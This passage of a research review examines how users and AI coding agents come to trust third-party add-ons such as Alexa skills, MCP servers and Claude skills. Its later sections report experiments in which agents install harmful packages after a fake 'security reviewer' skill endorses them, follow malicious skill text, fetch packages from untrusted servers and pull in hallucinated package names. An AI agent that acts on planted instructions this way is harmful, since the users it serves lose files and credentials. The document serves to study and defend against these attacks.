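Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding How Enterprises Adopt the Model Context Protocol for LLM-Driven Software Engineering*, interviewed 20 practitioners from eight internet and financial companies about uses, faults, security risks and hopes for the future. Seventy percent wanted central registries for MCP tools, but their reason was to avoid building the same tool twice. The financial companies avoided connections to outside services, so they rarely had to decide whether to trust an unknown publisher.

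Two studies are about how much control people hand over to the personal agent OpenClaw. *Assistant or Actor?* (2026) covers 20 people who tried it in sessions of about 45 minutes. None had used it or a comparable agent before, so they could describe first impressions but not how they choose skills. *Value-Sensitive Delegation in Everyday AI Agent Use* (2026) draws on Reddit posts by early users. Its percentages are shares of posts and may not match shares of users, because one person may have written many posts and people may post mainly about experiences they find remarkable.

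*Agent Skills in the Wild* (2026), a study of security flaws in public skills, leaves user studies of how people assess trust to future work. It also advises users to prefer skills from official sources, which assumes that people can tell which sources are official. User studies would need to test that assumption, among other things.

### From what people say to what they install

Even a good survey of what users believe would not fully show how they act. In the study by Song and colleagues, a developer with security experience was the only one of the 20 participants to identify all four malicious servers. Yet in the interview, this developer described checking an agent's warnings the first couple of times and then deciding to "just approve everything by default". Nine of the 20 admitted to neglecting warnings and permission requests after their first few uses.

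Before they knew that any of the 13 servers were malicious, 15 of the 20 participants picked at least one malicious server for a travel-planning agent. They chose 3.15 servers on average, and three random picks would include a malicious one about 71% of the time. The result suggests that participants were no better than chance at avoiding malicious servers, but not that a badge or brand drew them to those servers.

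Some people understand the risk and accept it. Seven participants in Ma and colleagues' interviews described trading privacy for useful features, often without reading the privacy documents. One, who called himself a tech enthusiast, said he knew what he was giving up and was happy with the trade. Such a person would count as well informed in a survey, yet he might install the same add-ons as someone who wrongly believed OpenAI had checked them all.

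The gap also appears in Zou's larger sample. More than 80% of respondents were concerned about how companies use their conversations, but only 18% said they had ever paid for a plan with better privacy protection. Zou counted how many of five protective tools, such as temporary chats and deleting history, each person reported using. People who knew whether their assistant trains on conversations reported using 0.34 more tools than those who didn't, after controlling for their other attitudes and characteristics. Each extra point of concern on a five-point scale was associated with only 0.17 more tools. Knowing more may lead people to protect themselves, or they may learn more by doing so.

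Interview questions can also create beliefs, since someone who works out an answer in front of a researcher may have had no opinion when clicking "Allow". In the interviews about custom GPTs, people who had never made one often answered "I don't know", and others said they hoped the data went where it should. One woman who had used a GPT to write a CV said she paid less attention to what she was sharing while absorbed in the task.

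Records of behaviour have the opposite weakness, because they show what people installed but not why. Snyk's *What nearly 10,000 developer environments reveal about agentic development risk* (2026) reports that 50.8% of developers had at least one MCP server installed. In a separate group of the company's business customers, 22.8% had at least one skill. Snyk sells security tools for this kind of software, but the lack of information about developers' reasons is a bigger limitation. A developer might install a server after reading its code, because an employer requires it, or because it appeared in a list with Anthropic's name at the top.

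## Experiments on whether people notice who made an add-on and heed badges

Experiments can show why people trust an add-on, which installation records can't, because researchers choose what people see and change one thing at a time. The closest experiments to the case of AI assistants involve add-ons that outside developers write for Alexa, Amazon's voice assistant. Amazon also calls these add-ons "skills", but an Alexa skill is a voice app that usually runs on its developer's own server, while a Claude skill is a folder of instructions that someone installs. Users of both products have a similar difficulty telling where information comes from, because Alexa speaks in the same voice whether Amazon or an outside developer wrote the words, and Claude usually uses its own words to report what a connector found.

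### A stranger's words in Alexa's voice

In *Alexa, Who Am I Speaking To?* (2020), Major, Huang and colleagues surveyed 237 people in spring 2019, when outside developers had published more than 50,000 Alexa skills. The participants were 103 students at a US university and 134 workers on Mechanical Turk, a site where people do small tasks for pay.

The survey first asked whether the statement "Everything Alexa says is programmed by Amazon" was true or false. It is false, but 62.4% of participants thought it was true. Participants then watched a video in which a user opens a bedtime-story skill, Alexa asks for a name, and the user answers "Benji". The researchers had written this skill as outside developers, so both they and Amazon received the name, but 41.4% thought only Amazon knew it. When explaining their answers, only 25% showed they understood that the developer received the name directly.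 Many of the others discussed whether Amazon would pass it on.

Major and colleagues then explained the difference between Amazon's own functions and third-party skills, and excluded 51 people who failed attention and comprehension checks. The remaining participants watched five more videos and judged who had made each function. Most (79.7%) recognised the quiz show Jeopardy as third-party, but only 33.3% recognised a baseball-scores skill, and 3.0%, or about seven people, recognised a skill that offered to switch on parental controls. The researchers had built the parental-controls skill themselves, and Alexa had no such voice command at the time. People who guessed would have done much better than 3%, so participants must have shared a mistaken belief about what Amazon provides.

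They also heard five recordings of possible system messages, three of which were fake. One fake said that the device had lost its Wi-Fi connection and that the user should hold down a button to reconnect it, which would have started a hard reset. 88.6% of participants believed it was a real system message. Major and colleagues note that they didn't test whether people would follow the instruction.

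Many students said they judged a message real because it suited the device or sounded right. One wrote, "It sounds official?" Some claimed to have heard the Wi-Fi message before, although the researchers had made it up.

Jeopardy was easier, which Major and colleagues think may be because players hear the show's host, Alex Trebek, instead of Alexa. That is plausible, but the name may also have helped, since Jeopardy is a famous television programme that few people associate with Amazon. With only one clip of this kind, the study can't separate the effect of the voice from that of the name.

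Amazon's Echo smart speaker did provide a visual clue, a coloured light that outside developers can't control. But it flashes blue during some of Amazon's own skills as well as third-party ones, so it couldn't have reliably distinguished them. No student mentioned the light in the explanations. That is weak evidence that people ignore it, since the students were explaining their answers about sound recordings.

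The last part of the survey shows how someone could open a third-party skill by accident. Most participants wrongly thought that "please go away" (54.8%) and "there's a bug over there" (68.6%) could not open an Alexa skill, but the researchers had built private skills that opened with these phrases. Most participants (90.7%) also thought Amazon's own system let them mute the device by voice, which was impossible at the time, so a fake mute function would have met their expectations. However, 88.6% correctly believed that Alexa couldn't change their Amazon password by voice, which Major and colleagues see as a sign that people can learn which requests are suspicious.

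Claude users can have the same experience, because Claude can load a skill that they never asked for by name.

### Whether experience helps

Major and colleagues concluded that people who use Alexa more are more likely to mistake a third-party skill for one of Amazon's. They compared their whole sample with the 41 people in it who had owned an Alexa device for at least a year and used it several times a day.

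| Question | All 237 participants | 41 frequent users |
|---|---|---|
| Item added to an Amazon cart: rightly said only Amazon knew | 46.8% | 65.9% |
| Name given to an outsider's story skill: wrongly said only Amazon knew | 41.4% | 56.1% |
| Baseball scores: recognised as third-party | 33.3% | 22.0% |
| Parental controls: recognised as third-party | 3.0% | 4.9% |
| Fake Wi-Fi message: believed it was real | 88.6% | 92.7% |

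In the first two rows, frequent users were more likely to answer "only Amazon", which made them right about the shopping cart and wrong about the story. They seem to have assumed more readily that Amazon was behind everything. That could come from trust in the brand or from habit, since someone who mostly sets alarms and asks for the time is usually dealing with Amazon.

The differences in the other rows are less impressive. Only nine of the 41 frequent users recognised the baseball skill, but with a group this small the true rate could plausibly be between about 12% and 37%, a range that includes the rate for the whole sample. The gap for the Wi-Fi message is fewer than two people.

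Another problem is that differences that look like the result of experience with Alexa may be differences between paid online workers and students. All 41 frequent users came from Mechanical Turk, because the researchers didn't ask the students how often they used Alexa. Three quarters of the Mechanical Turk workers owned an Alexa device, compared with a fifth of the students. About 40% of the students were studying something related to engineering.

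The statistics make this a serious concern. Major and colleagues used a chi-squared test, which estimates how likely a gap at least as large as the observed one would be if the groups didn't really differ. For the statement about Amazon programming everything, this probability was about 0.00002 when they compared students with online workers and 0.0496 when they compared owners with non-owners. They read such small probabilities as evidence that the answers didn't depend on the group, but small probabilities are evidence that they did. Owners were wrong more often than non-owners (69% compared with about 56%), but the difference between students and online workers was clearer. The study shows that owning an Alexa device doesn't guarantee understanding it, but it doesn't establish that using one makes people worse at telling who made a skill.

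### When the maker's name is on the screen

People who install an Alexa skill through Amazon's app or website get more information than they would from a speaker. The GasBuddy skill's page, for example, includes "by GasBuddy" and the permissions the skill requests. *Do Users Really Know Alexa?* (2023) examined whether users notice and understand this information. In 2020, Zhang, Vardhan and colleagues surveyed 124 American Alexa users on Mechanical Turk, then had a separate group of 41 people install and use real skills and answer questions about them.

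When the survey asked who had requested a skill's permissions, 71% answered Amazon or Alexa. Nobody chose the correct answer, the third-party skill. The results were similar for account linking, which lets a skill access a user's account with another company, such as Google. Of the 107 people who had used it, 100 thought Amazon or Alexa had made the request.

A score of zero is suspicious, because some people should pick the right answer by chance. In the second group, 20 of the 28 people who tried a skill that required permissions failed to realise that Amazon didn't own or manage it, so eight apparently did. The share depends on how researchers ask, but most people in both groups got it wrong. One participant reasoned that Amazon had sold the speaker and hosted the page where the skill was enabled, so the request must be Amazon's too.

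In the survey, 42.3% said they had looked at the permission prompt, but only 9.2% said they had read the descriptions in it. A participant in the second group said, "I just keep clicking. The skill should be safe I think." Every skill's page had a link to a warning that the skill's content could change after Amazon's review. None of the survey respondents had noticed it, and only 21 of the 124 understood it when the researchers showed it to them.

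Zhang and colleagues also found that people understood some disclosures much better than others. Respondents saw a log-in page for linking an account, and 89% of those shown Amazon's page understood what they would be agreeing to (32 of 36), compared with 73% for Google's (24 of 33) and 29% for Best Buy's (11 of 38). Wording and layout therefore matter a great deal, although people may also have known Amazon's page from experience.

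In a second comparison, among people who linked an account, 83.3% of those who used Amazon or Twitter noticed a warning, but only two of the ten who used the running app Strava did. The difference is less informative than it looks, because Strava users had little to notice on a page where the researchers had found no statement of what the skill would receive.

These misunderstandings and the warnings seldom stopped anyone from installing a skill. Of the 124 survey respondents, only six had ever decided against installing one, three of them because of the permissions. Another 114 never had, and four couldn't remember. Many Alexa skills just tell jokes or answer trivia questions, so never turning one down isn't necessarily careless. In the second group, two people refused a skill that stores Wi-Fi passwords because of what it requested, one of them calling it "an app that I know little about".

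That refusal shows that people can be cautious without reading a label when a request seems strange. This caution helps less against an add-on whose requests look normal. A skill that drafts release notes, for example, has an obvious reason to read the project's files, no matter who wrote it.

After hearing about the results, Amazon stopped switching permissions on by default, so users now have to select the ones they want to grant. A provider can make this kind of change without teaching users about developers.

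### Labels that people can hear

If Alexa's voice leads people to credit Amazon, one remedy is to have the assistant say that someone else is involved. *Hey Alexa, Who Am I Talking to?* (2022) studied active Alexa users as they listened to real skills and interacted with them in the official app. Most participants assumed that Amazon had developed the third-party skills, and they couldn't correctly tell which skills Alexa would start on its own. This supports the finding of Major and colleagues, this time with people who used the product themselves instead of watching clips. The study also tested several spoken indicators of who had made a skill and concluded that users would benefit from them.

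Telling users aloud that a skill comes from a third party would correct the most common mistake. Reading out the developer's name is riskier because the name may be false. An analysis of 90,194 Alexa skills showed that Amazon's review let people publish under any company name.

In *Privacy by Voice*, Sabir, S.B. and colleagues (2026) studied what kind of announcement people would tolerate. They first interviewed 21 Alexa users, about half of whom didn't know that skills came from third parties. One woman thought the brown-noise skill she used was part of Alexa. Several interviewees wanted a warning before a skill asked for personal information, and one suggested giving third-party skills a different voice as "a very natural way to let people know that it's someone else". Others worried that constant warnings would annoy people, who would learn to ignore them.

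The researchers then made videos of a to-do-list skill that asks for personal information. Some versions asked for a phone number to send reminders, and others asked for a home address for no good reason. Notices of about ten seconds told the user that the information would go to the skill's third-party developers. Each of 160 participants watched the skill without a notice and then with five of the notices, and rated whether they would like Alexa to adopt each one.

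People preferred notices that came before the request for information, and they preferred Alexa's usual voice. The voice had the clearest effect. The researchers tested ten pairs of notices that differed only in voice, and they estimated that Alexa's voice did better in every pair. The best-liked notices scored about 4 out of 5. When the skill asked for an address it didn't need, participants gave the highest rating to a notice that stopped the conversation until the user agreed.

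This is compatible with the Jeopardy result because the two studies changed different things. In the Jeopardy clip, the outsider's content had its own voice, while Sabir and colleagues kept the skill in Alexa's voice and changed only the voice of the warning. Since the warning came from Alexa, it makes sense for Alexa to deliver it, and a design could do this while giving the skill its own voice.

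The ratings also measure what people like, which may differ from what helps them. The study didn't test whether participants remembered who would receive the phone number or whether they would have refused to give it. People could like a short, familiar notice because it is easy to ignore. A provider would learn more by comparing the share of users who can name the recipient after hearing a notice with the share who can do so without one.

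The same choice arises in text. Major and colleagues describe a conflict between making a conversation seamless and showing who is taking part in it. A chat assistant can reduce this conflict by displaying an outside company's name and logo beside the answer, without interrupting the user. That may be why the interviewees described earlier recognised Expedia as separate from ChatGPT.

### What happened when Chrome hid a badge

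A label can show users that a third party made an add-on, and a badge can also show that somebody has checked the third party. The best test of whether such marks change behaviour comes from web browsers.

For years, website owners could buy an *extended-validation certificate*, for which a certificate company confirms the legal identity of the organisation behind the site. Browsers then displayed the organisation's name and country next to the web address, so a bank's site would show the bank's legal name, while an imitation would normally show only its address.

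This defence depends on users noticing that the name is missing. *The Web's Identity Crisis* (Thompson, Shelton and colleagues, 2019) tested whether they do. The researchers, who worked at Google, stopped Chrome from showing the organisation's name to one group of users and kept it for another. The experiment was many orders of magnitude larger than any earlier study of these certificates. Removing the name left most measures of user behaviour unchanged.

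That result fits earlier research on browsers. Stebila (2010) lists four signs that experts told users to check, including the lock icon and the company name on an extended-validation certificate, and notes that many studies found people didn't check them properly. In one eye-tracking study, people often looked at the lock while logging in but stopped looking for security information afterwards.

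By August 2019, Chrome and Firefox had both announced that they would stop displaying the certificates prominently, according to Hunt's *How Everything We're Told About Website Identity Assurance is Wrong*. The certificates still worked technically. Hunt, a long-standing critic of them, objects that the certificate company DigiCert kept making false claims about their usefulness. Like TRUSTe with its seals, DigiCert has a reason to overstate the effect of a mark it sells.

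Thompson and colleagues also proposed that marks in general should warn of problems instead of confirming that all is well. Their presentation compares a "check engine" light, which alerts a driver to a problem, with an "engine OK" light, which would be on nearly all the time. Few drivers would notice if the "engine OK" light went out. Chrome was moving toward showing only warnings. Version 67 labelled encrypted sites "Secure", version 69 showed only a lock, and the plan was to show nothing at all.

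Users have to notice for themselves when Anthropic's "Verified" label is missing. The reminder that Claude shows before someone connects a Community connector is closer to a warning. The Chrome experiment suggests that the reminder protects people better, though they can learn to click past reminders too.

The Chrome result may not apply directly to marketplaces. Someone who visits a bank's website has usually chosen the bank already, and the organisation's name appears only after the page opens. A marketplace badge appears while the user is still comparing unfamiliar add-ons, when even a weak sign might affect the choice. Most people Song and colleagues interviewed about MCP servers said that marks such as verified icons could raise their trust. The Chrome users gave no such opinion and hardly changed their behaviour, but they also had less reason to consult a badge.

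The effect of a store badge is also hard to measure from public data. Suppose add-ons with a "featured" label have ten times as many installations as the rest. The label may attract users, but the store probably chose popular, well-made add-ons to feature, and it may list them first. Only the store's operator can easily isolate the label's effect, by hiding it from a random group of visitors and keeping the order of the list the same, as Thompson and colleagues did with the organisation's name.

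People can also misjudge what a store's categories guarantee. A study of children's voice apps identified 28 Alexa skills for children that contained inappropriate content or asked for personal information. Many parents in the study did not believe these skills were designed for families, although Amazon listed them under "Kids". The parents may have assumed that Amazon would keep such material out of the category, or they may have reasonably judged the skills only by their content.

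### Mistaking the maker and trusting the brand

Most of these studies measure only whether people can tell who made something. A person may think that Amazon made the baseball skill and feel no more or less comfortable using it. Another may avoid the skill because they distrust Amazon.

Zhang and colleagues come closest to linking people's beliefs about who owns a skill to whether they consider it safe. They conclude that more than two thirds of the people they surveyed considered third-party skills safe because they thought Amazon owned them. But the 71% in their results is the share who thought that Amazon or Alexa had requested the permissions. The link to safety rests mainly on some participants' explanations, which make it believable but can't show how many people reasoned that way or whether they would have refused the skill if they had known it was third-party.

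Bispham et al. (2023), in *Misinformation in third party voice applications*, suggest that users may find misleading health advice more credible if they think it comes from Amazon than if they know a stranger wrote it. They did not test this.

Even if both suggestions are right, they describe mistaken identity, not spillover in the strict sense. The Alexa experiments were not designed to detect spillover. Major and colleagues taught participants that third-party skills exist, but asked them only to identify such skills, not whether they would trust them.

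### Counting installations with and without the provider's name

None of these experiments compares how many people install the same add-on with and without a provider's name on it. To test this, researchers could list a harmless release-notes skill by an unknown developer on an imitation marketplace like the one Song and colleagues built, and randomly assign visitors to one of three pages.

Every page says that the skill works with Claude, because compatibility is a good reason to install something and has nothing to do with trust. The first page carries an invented marketplace's name. The second is identical except that Anthropic's name is at the top. The third also has Anthropic's name, along with a clear statement that an outside developer wrote the skill and Anthropic has not checked it. Here is what the results might look like, with invented numbers:

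| Page | Visitors who install the skill |
|---|---|
| Unknown marketplace | 20% |
| Anthropic's name | 32% |
| Anthropic's name and a statement about who made and checked the skill | 26% |

In this example, Anthropic's name adds 12 percentage points. Six of those points disappear when visitors are told who made the skill and that nobody at Anthropic checked it, so they depended on mistaken beliefs about the maker or the checks. The other six remain and are the best estimate of spillover in the strict sense. Researchers would still have to ask visitors afterwards who made the skill, because some would miss the statement and their mistakes would inflate the estimate.

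To find out which mistaken belief matters more, the researchers would need a fourth page that names the outside developer but doesn't mention checks. If installations fell to 26% there too, the belief that Anthropic wrote the skill probably matters more. If they stayed near 32%, the belief that Anthropic had checked it is more likely to be the cause.

The study would need more participants than the Alexa surveys. Major and colleagues had 237, and Zhang and colleagues had 165 across two studies. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between 26% and 32% at the usual level of statistical significance, researchers would need about 900 people per page, or 3,600 for all four.

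Participants should also have something at stake. People choosing tools for an imaginary project may ignore risks that would matter on a work computer that stores passwords. Researchers could have participants install the skill on their own machines, as long as it is harmless and they are told afterwards that Anthropic was not involved with the page.

Some versions of the skill could also ask for a permission that isn't needed for release notes, such as access to the user's email. It may do no harm if Anthropic's name leads people to install an ordinary skill more often. But if the name also made them more willing to grant the unnecessary permission, that would be evidence that it makes them less cautious.

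A provider could run a simpler trial in its own directory. For example, Anthropic could hide the "Verified" label from a random half of visitors for a few weeks and compare which connectors each half installs. It could also test two wordings of the reminder about Community connectors and ask people the next day who made the connector they had added. Google ran its Chrome experiment in much the same way and removed the badge after finding that it made little difference.

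## Experiments on AI agents that choose and install add-ons

Badge trials assume that a person looks at the marketplace page, but programmers now often leave installation to a coding agent. When a user tells Claude Code or GitHub's Copilot to set up a project, the agent reads the project's documentation and installs the packages listed there (bundles of reusable code from a public registry). *Setup Complete, Now You Are Compromised* (Bagmar and Saraf, 2026) notes that this removes the short pause before pressing Enter when a programmer might spot a misspelled name or an unfamiliar source.

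Skills lead agents to install more software in the same way. *Carried-Over and Agent-Native Threats in the Supply Chain of LLM Agent Skills* (2026) reports that SKILL.md files contain 6.6 to 22.8 times as many risky install instructions as the skills' installers do, and the model reads SKILL.md every time it uses the skill. Even if a user reviews a skill carefully, the agent can install packages the user never saw.

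What the agent accepts therefore matters as much as what the user accepts. Accepting a skill can count as trust even if the agent has no beliefs. *Can Agents Trust Their Skills?* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) judges trust by how the agent's software handles a skill's text, for example whether it presents the text to the model as instructions to follow.

### A favourable review before a harmful request

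Xie, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Benign in Isolation, Harmful in Composition*, tested whether a good review makes an agent accept a harmful skill. In a simulated environment, they gave each model 401 opportunities to install something harmful, then repeated the requests after another skill, which presented itself as a security reviewer, had given a favourable assessment in the same session. They counted an installation only if the environment recorded it, not if the model merely described it.

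| Model | Installed without a review | Installed after a favourable review |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0 (0%) | 101 (25%) |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0 (0%) | 401 (100%) |
| GPT-5.4 | 0 (0%) | 387 (97%) |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 22 (5%) | 392 (98%) |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | 0 (0%) | 401 (100%) |

Four of the five models refused every request until they saw the review, after which three of those four accepted nearly all requests. Relying on a review can be reasonable, and people do it too, but it is a mistake to accept one without asking who wrote it. Anyone can publish a skill labeled as a security reviewer, so in Mittal's terms this credential costs a dishonest author almost nothing.

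The result resembles trust transfer between linked websites. But Xie and colleagues compared a favourable review with no review, so their result doesn't measure brand trust spillover. Measuring that would require comparing a review in a provider's name with the same review from a stranger.

The test did not include newer models such as Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6, and nobody appears to have published a rerun on them. The same paper includes GPT-5.5 in a related test, in which agents decided whether to approve risky requests in areas such as finance and privacy. GPT-5.5 approved 2.9% of them after reading unrelated material and 17.6% after another skill had given a positive but non-binding opinion. GPT-5.4, which the security review had swayed almost completely, went from 9.5% to 7.3%. How much a model defers to an endorsement therefore seems to depend on the decision it is making.

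### Whether coding assistants look for evidence

*Do AI Coding Assistants Check Before They Install?* (Shan, 2026) measured whether agents look at stronger evidence than another skill's opinion. Shan deposited the full protocol before the first trial, which prevents choosing the analysis after seeing the results. Shan made modified copies of six research-software projects, three for supercomputing and three for quantum computing, and added different kinds of evidence about where the software came from. Some copies had a signed release, and others had a build attestation, a signed record of the source and the system that produced a file.

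Three models received requests to install these copies, in a total of 1,920 trials. Shan scored the trials from logs of the files the agents opened and the commands they ran, not from what the agents said they had done.

| Evidence added to the project | Trials | Trials in which the agent opened it before deciding |
|---|---|---|
| None | 384 | 0 |
| List of the software's components | 192 | 1 |
| Signed release | 192 | 0 |
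| Build attestation | 192 | 4 |
| Statement of the project's official channels | 192 | 2 |
| All four | 192 | 0 |

The agents opened these files, but in 2,114 trials, including a supplement of three more models, none ran a command to check a signature or an attestation. Some copies carried a signature or attestation from someone other than the project's declared maintainer, which an agent can't detect without checking.

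Shan treats the attestation as the only kind of evidence that did better than the control and says its 95% interval lies entirely above the control's, but the published intervals overlap slightly (0.8% to 5.2% for the attestation, 0% to 1.0% for the control). The copies with all four kinds of evidence also included an attestation, but no agent in the main study opened anything in those copies before deciding, and only one did in the supplement. Four trials are too few to show that attestations attract attention.

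In the main study, agents opened evidence before deciding in nine trials, all of them among the 360 run with Claude Sonnet 5. In the supplement, GPT-5.6 opened none in 72 trials and Claude Fable 5 opened none in 50, though with so few trials Fable's true rate could be as high as 7%. Requiring agents to ask for approval before each command made no clear difference (they opened evidence in 3 of 960 trials with the requirement and 6 of 960 without it). A script approved every request, so Shan could not measure what a cautious person would have stopped.

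The agents worked without internet access and installed from a copy already on the machine. Most of their install commands failed because the agents couldn't download other software the project needed. Shan had also chosen the project for them, so they may have had less reason to check than if they had been picking from a marketplace.

Across this test and the earlier one, agents gave great weight to a review that appeared in their session and almost none to evidence that they would have had to open. The models and tasks differ, but the results suggest that a skill's author can sway an agent more by claiming that the skill is safe than by publishing proof of where it came from.

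### Suspicious names and suspicious sources

Agents catch some imitations. Bagmar and Saraf changed the setup documents of test projects to point to the wrong software, then tested nine pairings of a model with a *harness*, the program that runs the model's commands. Nearly every pairing caught obvious misspellings of well-known packages. Plausible variants, such as a real name without its hyphen, were harder to catch. The agent in Cursor, a code editor, installed these in 28 of 30 runs, while Claude Opus 4.8 in Claude Code caught all 30.

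Most pairings did badly when the package's name looked ordinary but the documents directed the agent to fetch it from an untrusted server. Companies often run their own servers for internal packages, and Bagmar and Saraf think this is why models treat such an instruction as routine.

The harness mattered as much as the model. On identical files, Opus 4.8 caught an untrusted server on the local machine in 10 of 10 runs in Claude Code and 9 of 30 in Copilot's command-line tool. When the server had an outside web address, Claude Sonnet 4.6 caught it in none of 10 runs in Claude Code and all 10 in Copilot. Bagmar and Saraf attribute Claude Code's better result in the first case to a checkpoint before commands run, and Copilot's in the second to the security instructions it gives its models. Someone who chooses a wrapper because it runs Claude may therefore get quite different protection than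 Anthropic's own product provides.

In one attack, a program produced an error message with an instruction to install a package, and all nine pairings refused in every run. The same models followed bad instructions in a project's own documentation. They seem to judge an instruction partly by where it appears, which helps an attacker who can edit the documentation.

Explicit warnings helped only against the danger they mentioned. When Bagmar and Saraf told three OpenAI models to examine names and sources, detection of a hidden server rose from 0% to 93%. The same warning did not help the models detect package versions with known security flaws. After a separate instruction to check versions, Claude Sonnet 4.6 went from catching 2 of 10 to all 10. The models already had information about the flaws but didn't use it during setup.

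### What an agent does with a skill it already has

Wang and colleagues studied the harnesses of 11 open-source agents, including OpenClaw. They found three places in the code where a harness uses the fact that something came from a skill, in each case to grant permission and never to deny it. OpenClaw has a setting that automatically trusts programs bundled with an installed skill. Qwen Code turns a skill's own list of permitted tools into automatic approvals. Pochi classifies loading a skill as read-only, so it doesn't ask the user. None of the 11 could distinguish a command that a skill had suggested from one that the user had requested.

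This is close to trust spillover within the software, because the user's decision to install a skill becomes a reason to stop questioning it. In these three cases, it doesn't matter whether the provider or a stranger wrote the skill.

Wang and colleagues then wrote test skills and confirmed 104 ways a skill's text could make an agent do something harmful, such as disclosing a file. When they removed the skill and pasted the same text into an ordinary message, only 33 worked. They conclude that text influences an agent more when it arrives as a skill. That is plausible, since OpenClaw, for example, instructs its model to find the matching skill and follow it. But the comparison exaggerates the gap, because all 104 had already worked as skills. Agents behave differently from run to run, so some would probably have failed on a second attempt even as skills.

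Approval settings gave partial protection. Eight of the agents let users restrict what runs without permission, but 31 of 89 applicable routes still worked under the strictest usable settings. In some cases the settings didn't cover the operation, and in others the agent carried it out through code that didn't check them. The main tests used permissive settings and a single model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, so the routes might have worked less often with a more cautious model.

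*AgentTrap* (Zhuang, Xing and colleagues, 2026) compared models directly by giving agents ordinary office and programming tasks with a skill already installed. The skill was malicious in 91 tasks and harmless in 50. Agents often finished the visible task and carried out the harmful step as if it were part of the routine. In a minimal harness, the attack succeeded in 17 to 75 of the 91 tasks, depending on the model.

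Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the lowest count, 17, in the minimal harness, but this was partly luck, because it often showed no sign of reaching the malicious step. In Claude Code its count rose to 33, though it also blocked more attacks there, 56 compared with 30. The agents almost never refused the harmless tasks, so indiscriminate refusal does not explain the good scores. Zhuang and colleagues deliberately balanced the types of attack, so these counts do not measure how often users of a real marketplace come to harm.

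### Package names that models invent

AI agents sometimes try to install packages that don't exist because the model made up the name. An attacker can register such a name and put anything under it, which security researchers call *slopsquatting*. Spracklen and colleagues (2025) generated 576,000 code samples with 16 models. On average, 5.2% of the package references from commercial models and 21.7% of those from open-source models were invented.

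Churilov (2026), in *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, ran the same prompts on five newer models and checked the package names against the live registries in November 2026. The share of package mentions that were invented ranged from 3.6% (Claude Haiku 4.5) to 5.0% (GPT-5.4-mini). The rate for DeepSeek V3.2, whose weights are public, was 4.8%, so the gap between leading open and commercial models has closed. Smaller models still do much worse. *Evaluating Inference-Time Defenses Against Package Hallucination in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) reports a rate of 24.7% for Python across eight models, which fell to 11.5% when the models were given looked-up information (retrieval).

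All five models Churilov tested invented the same 104 names. By registering one of these names, an attacker could reach users of assistants from several providers, although the registries' rules prevent some from being registered.

People registered only 25 of the 2,282 invented names within about six months, and at least one of those packages carried malware. Churilov's list of the 104 names accidentally became public during that time, which made it possible to check whether publication attracts registrations. Publication had no visible effect (1.0% of the published names were registered, compared with 1.1% of the others), but the main comparison was too small to detect a rise to less than about 10%. The models also suggested at least 23 names under which registries had previously found and removed malware.

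Checking that a package exists before installing it isn't enough to protect an agent. *Names Can Hurt* (2026) found that half the package names invented by small models running on a user's own computer already belonged to low-quality or lookalike packages on PyPI, the main Python registry.

Here the provider's own assistant suggests the package, so no badge or marketplace is involved. A user who trusts the assistant's programming advice may extend that trust to whoever owns the package name.

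### Signs from deployed agents

Laboratory tests are good at finding causes. Bagmar and Saraf, for example, kept the model and files the same, so they could attribute a difference to the harness. Laboratory tests are much worse at showing how often deployed agents encounter a harmful add-on, or whether an employer's network would block the download. Xie's and Zhuang's teams also simulated the harmful effects, for good ethical reasons.

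In *Agent Skills Are Spreading Hallucinated npx Commands*, Eriksen describes a case from outside the laboratory. A model had made up a package name, react-codeshift, and people copied it from one skill to another until 237 GitHub repositories contained instructions for agents to install it. Eriksen registered the name in January 2026, before an attacker could, and the empty package began receiving downloads. Some of these may have come from automated services that copy or scan new packages, so they don't show how many agents followed the instructions.

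Kovacs's *'HalluSquatting' Turns AI Hallucinations Into Botnet Delivery Mechanism* (July 2026) reports that researchers ran their own code through popular AI assistants by using names that AI models had invented. A test in August 2026 used names that already appeared in companies' own files. Many companies now publish files called llms.txt, which guide AI agents through their websites. TechRadar's *Top AI tools including Claude, Codex, and Hermes installed suspicious code* reports that researchers found that such files on 120 domains referred to names nobody had registered. According to The News International's *AI coding agents can be tricked in under an hour, researchers find* (2026), the researchers registered a package name that one company's documentation already pointed to, and in less than an hour a Fortune 500 company's coding agent contacted their server. The agent had followed a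 document that a person would probably have trusted too. This shows that the method can work on a deployed agent, but estimating how often it works would require counting the agents that read the same file and installed nothing.

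## Measurements of AI marketplaces: how many add-ons are unsafe or imitations

Researchers and marketplaces have scanned tens of thousands of skills, and the share they report as unsafe ranges from 0.16% to 46.8%. Much of that variation comes from differences in what they count as unsafe.

If the release-notes skill's script always fetches the newest version of another package, whoever controls that package can change what the skill does. This makes the skill *vulnerable*, though its author may only have been careless. If the script sends the user's access keys to the author, the skill is *malicious*. If the skill's name suggests that Anthropic made it when someone else did, it is an *imitation*.

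### Flaws in a quarter of skills

*Agent Skills in the Wild* reports at least one vulnerability in 26.1% of the 31,132 skills it analysed. The researchers started with 42,447 skills, collected from two marketplaces, skills.rest and skillsmp.com, in December 2025, about two months after Claude Code gained the feature. They excluded duplicates, very short skills, non-English skills and 7,353 skills (17.3%) whose GitHub repositories no longer existed. Some of the missing skills were presumably abandoned projects, but people also take down malicious ones, so the analysed skills may be safer than the full collection was.

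One program searched each skill for risky patterns, such as code that reads stored passwords, and another looked for manipulative text. Claude 3.5 Sonnet then judged whatever either program had flagged. The researchers tested this system on 200 skills they had labelled by hand. Of the skills it called vulnerable, 86.7% were, and it found 82.5% of the vulnerable ones. The false alarms and missed skills roughly cancel in the total, and the researchers put the true share of vulnerable skills between 23% and 30%. The errors matter more when judging a single skill, since at that precision about 1,080 of the 8,126 skills called vulnerable had no flaw.

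The study defines vulnerability broadly, covering theft, careless code and habits that might one day allow harm, because its detector can't reliably tell them apart. A script that doesn't fix the version of a package it depends on counts as vulnerable. So do 67.4% of skills for security testers, which have to do dangerous things to be useful. Leaving out all skills for security testers lowers the overall figure to 24.8%. The study also reports that 5.2% of skills contain patterns "strongly suggesting malicious intent", but this figure comes from examining the files without running them.

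### Running the suspicious skills

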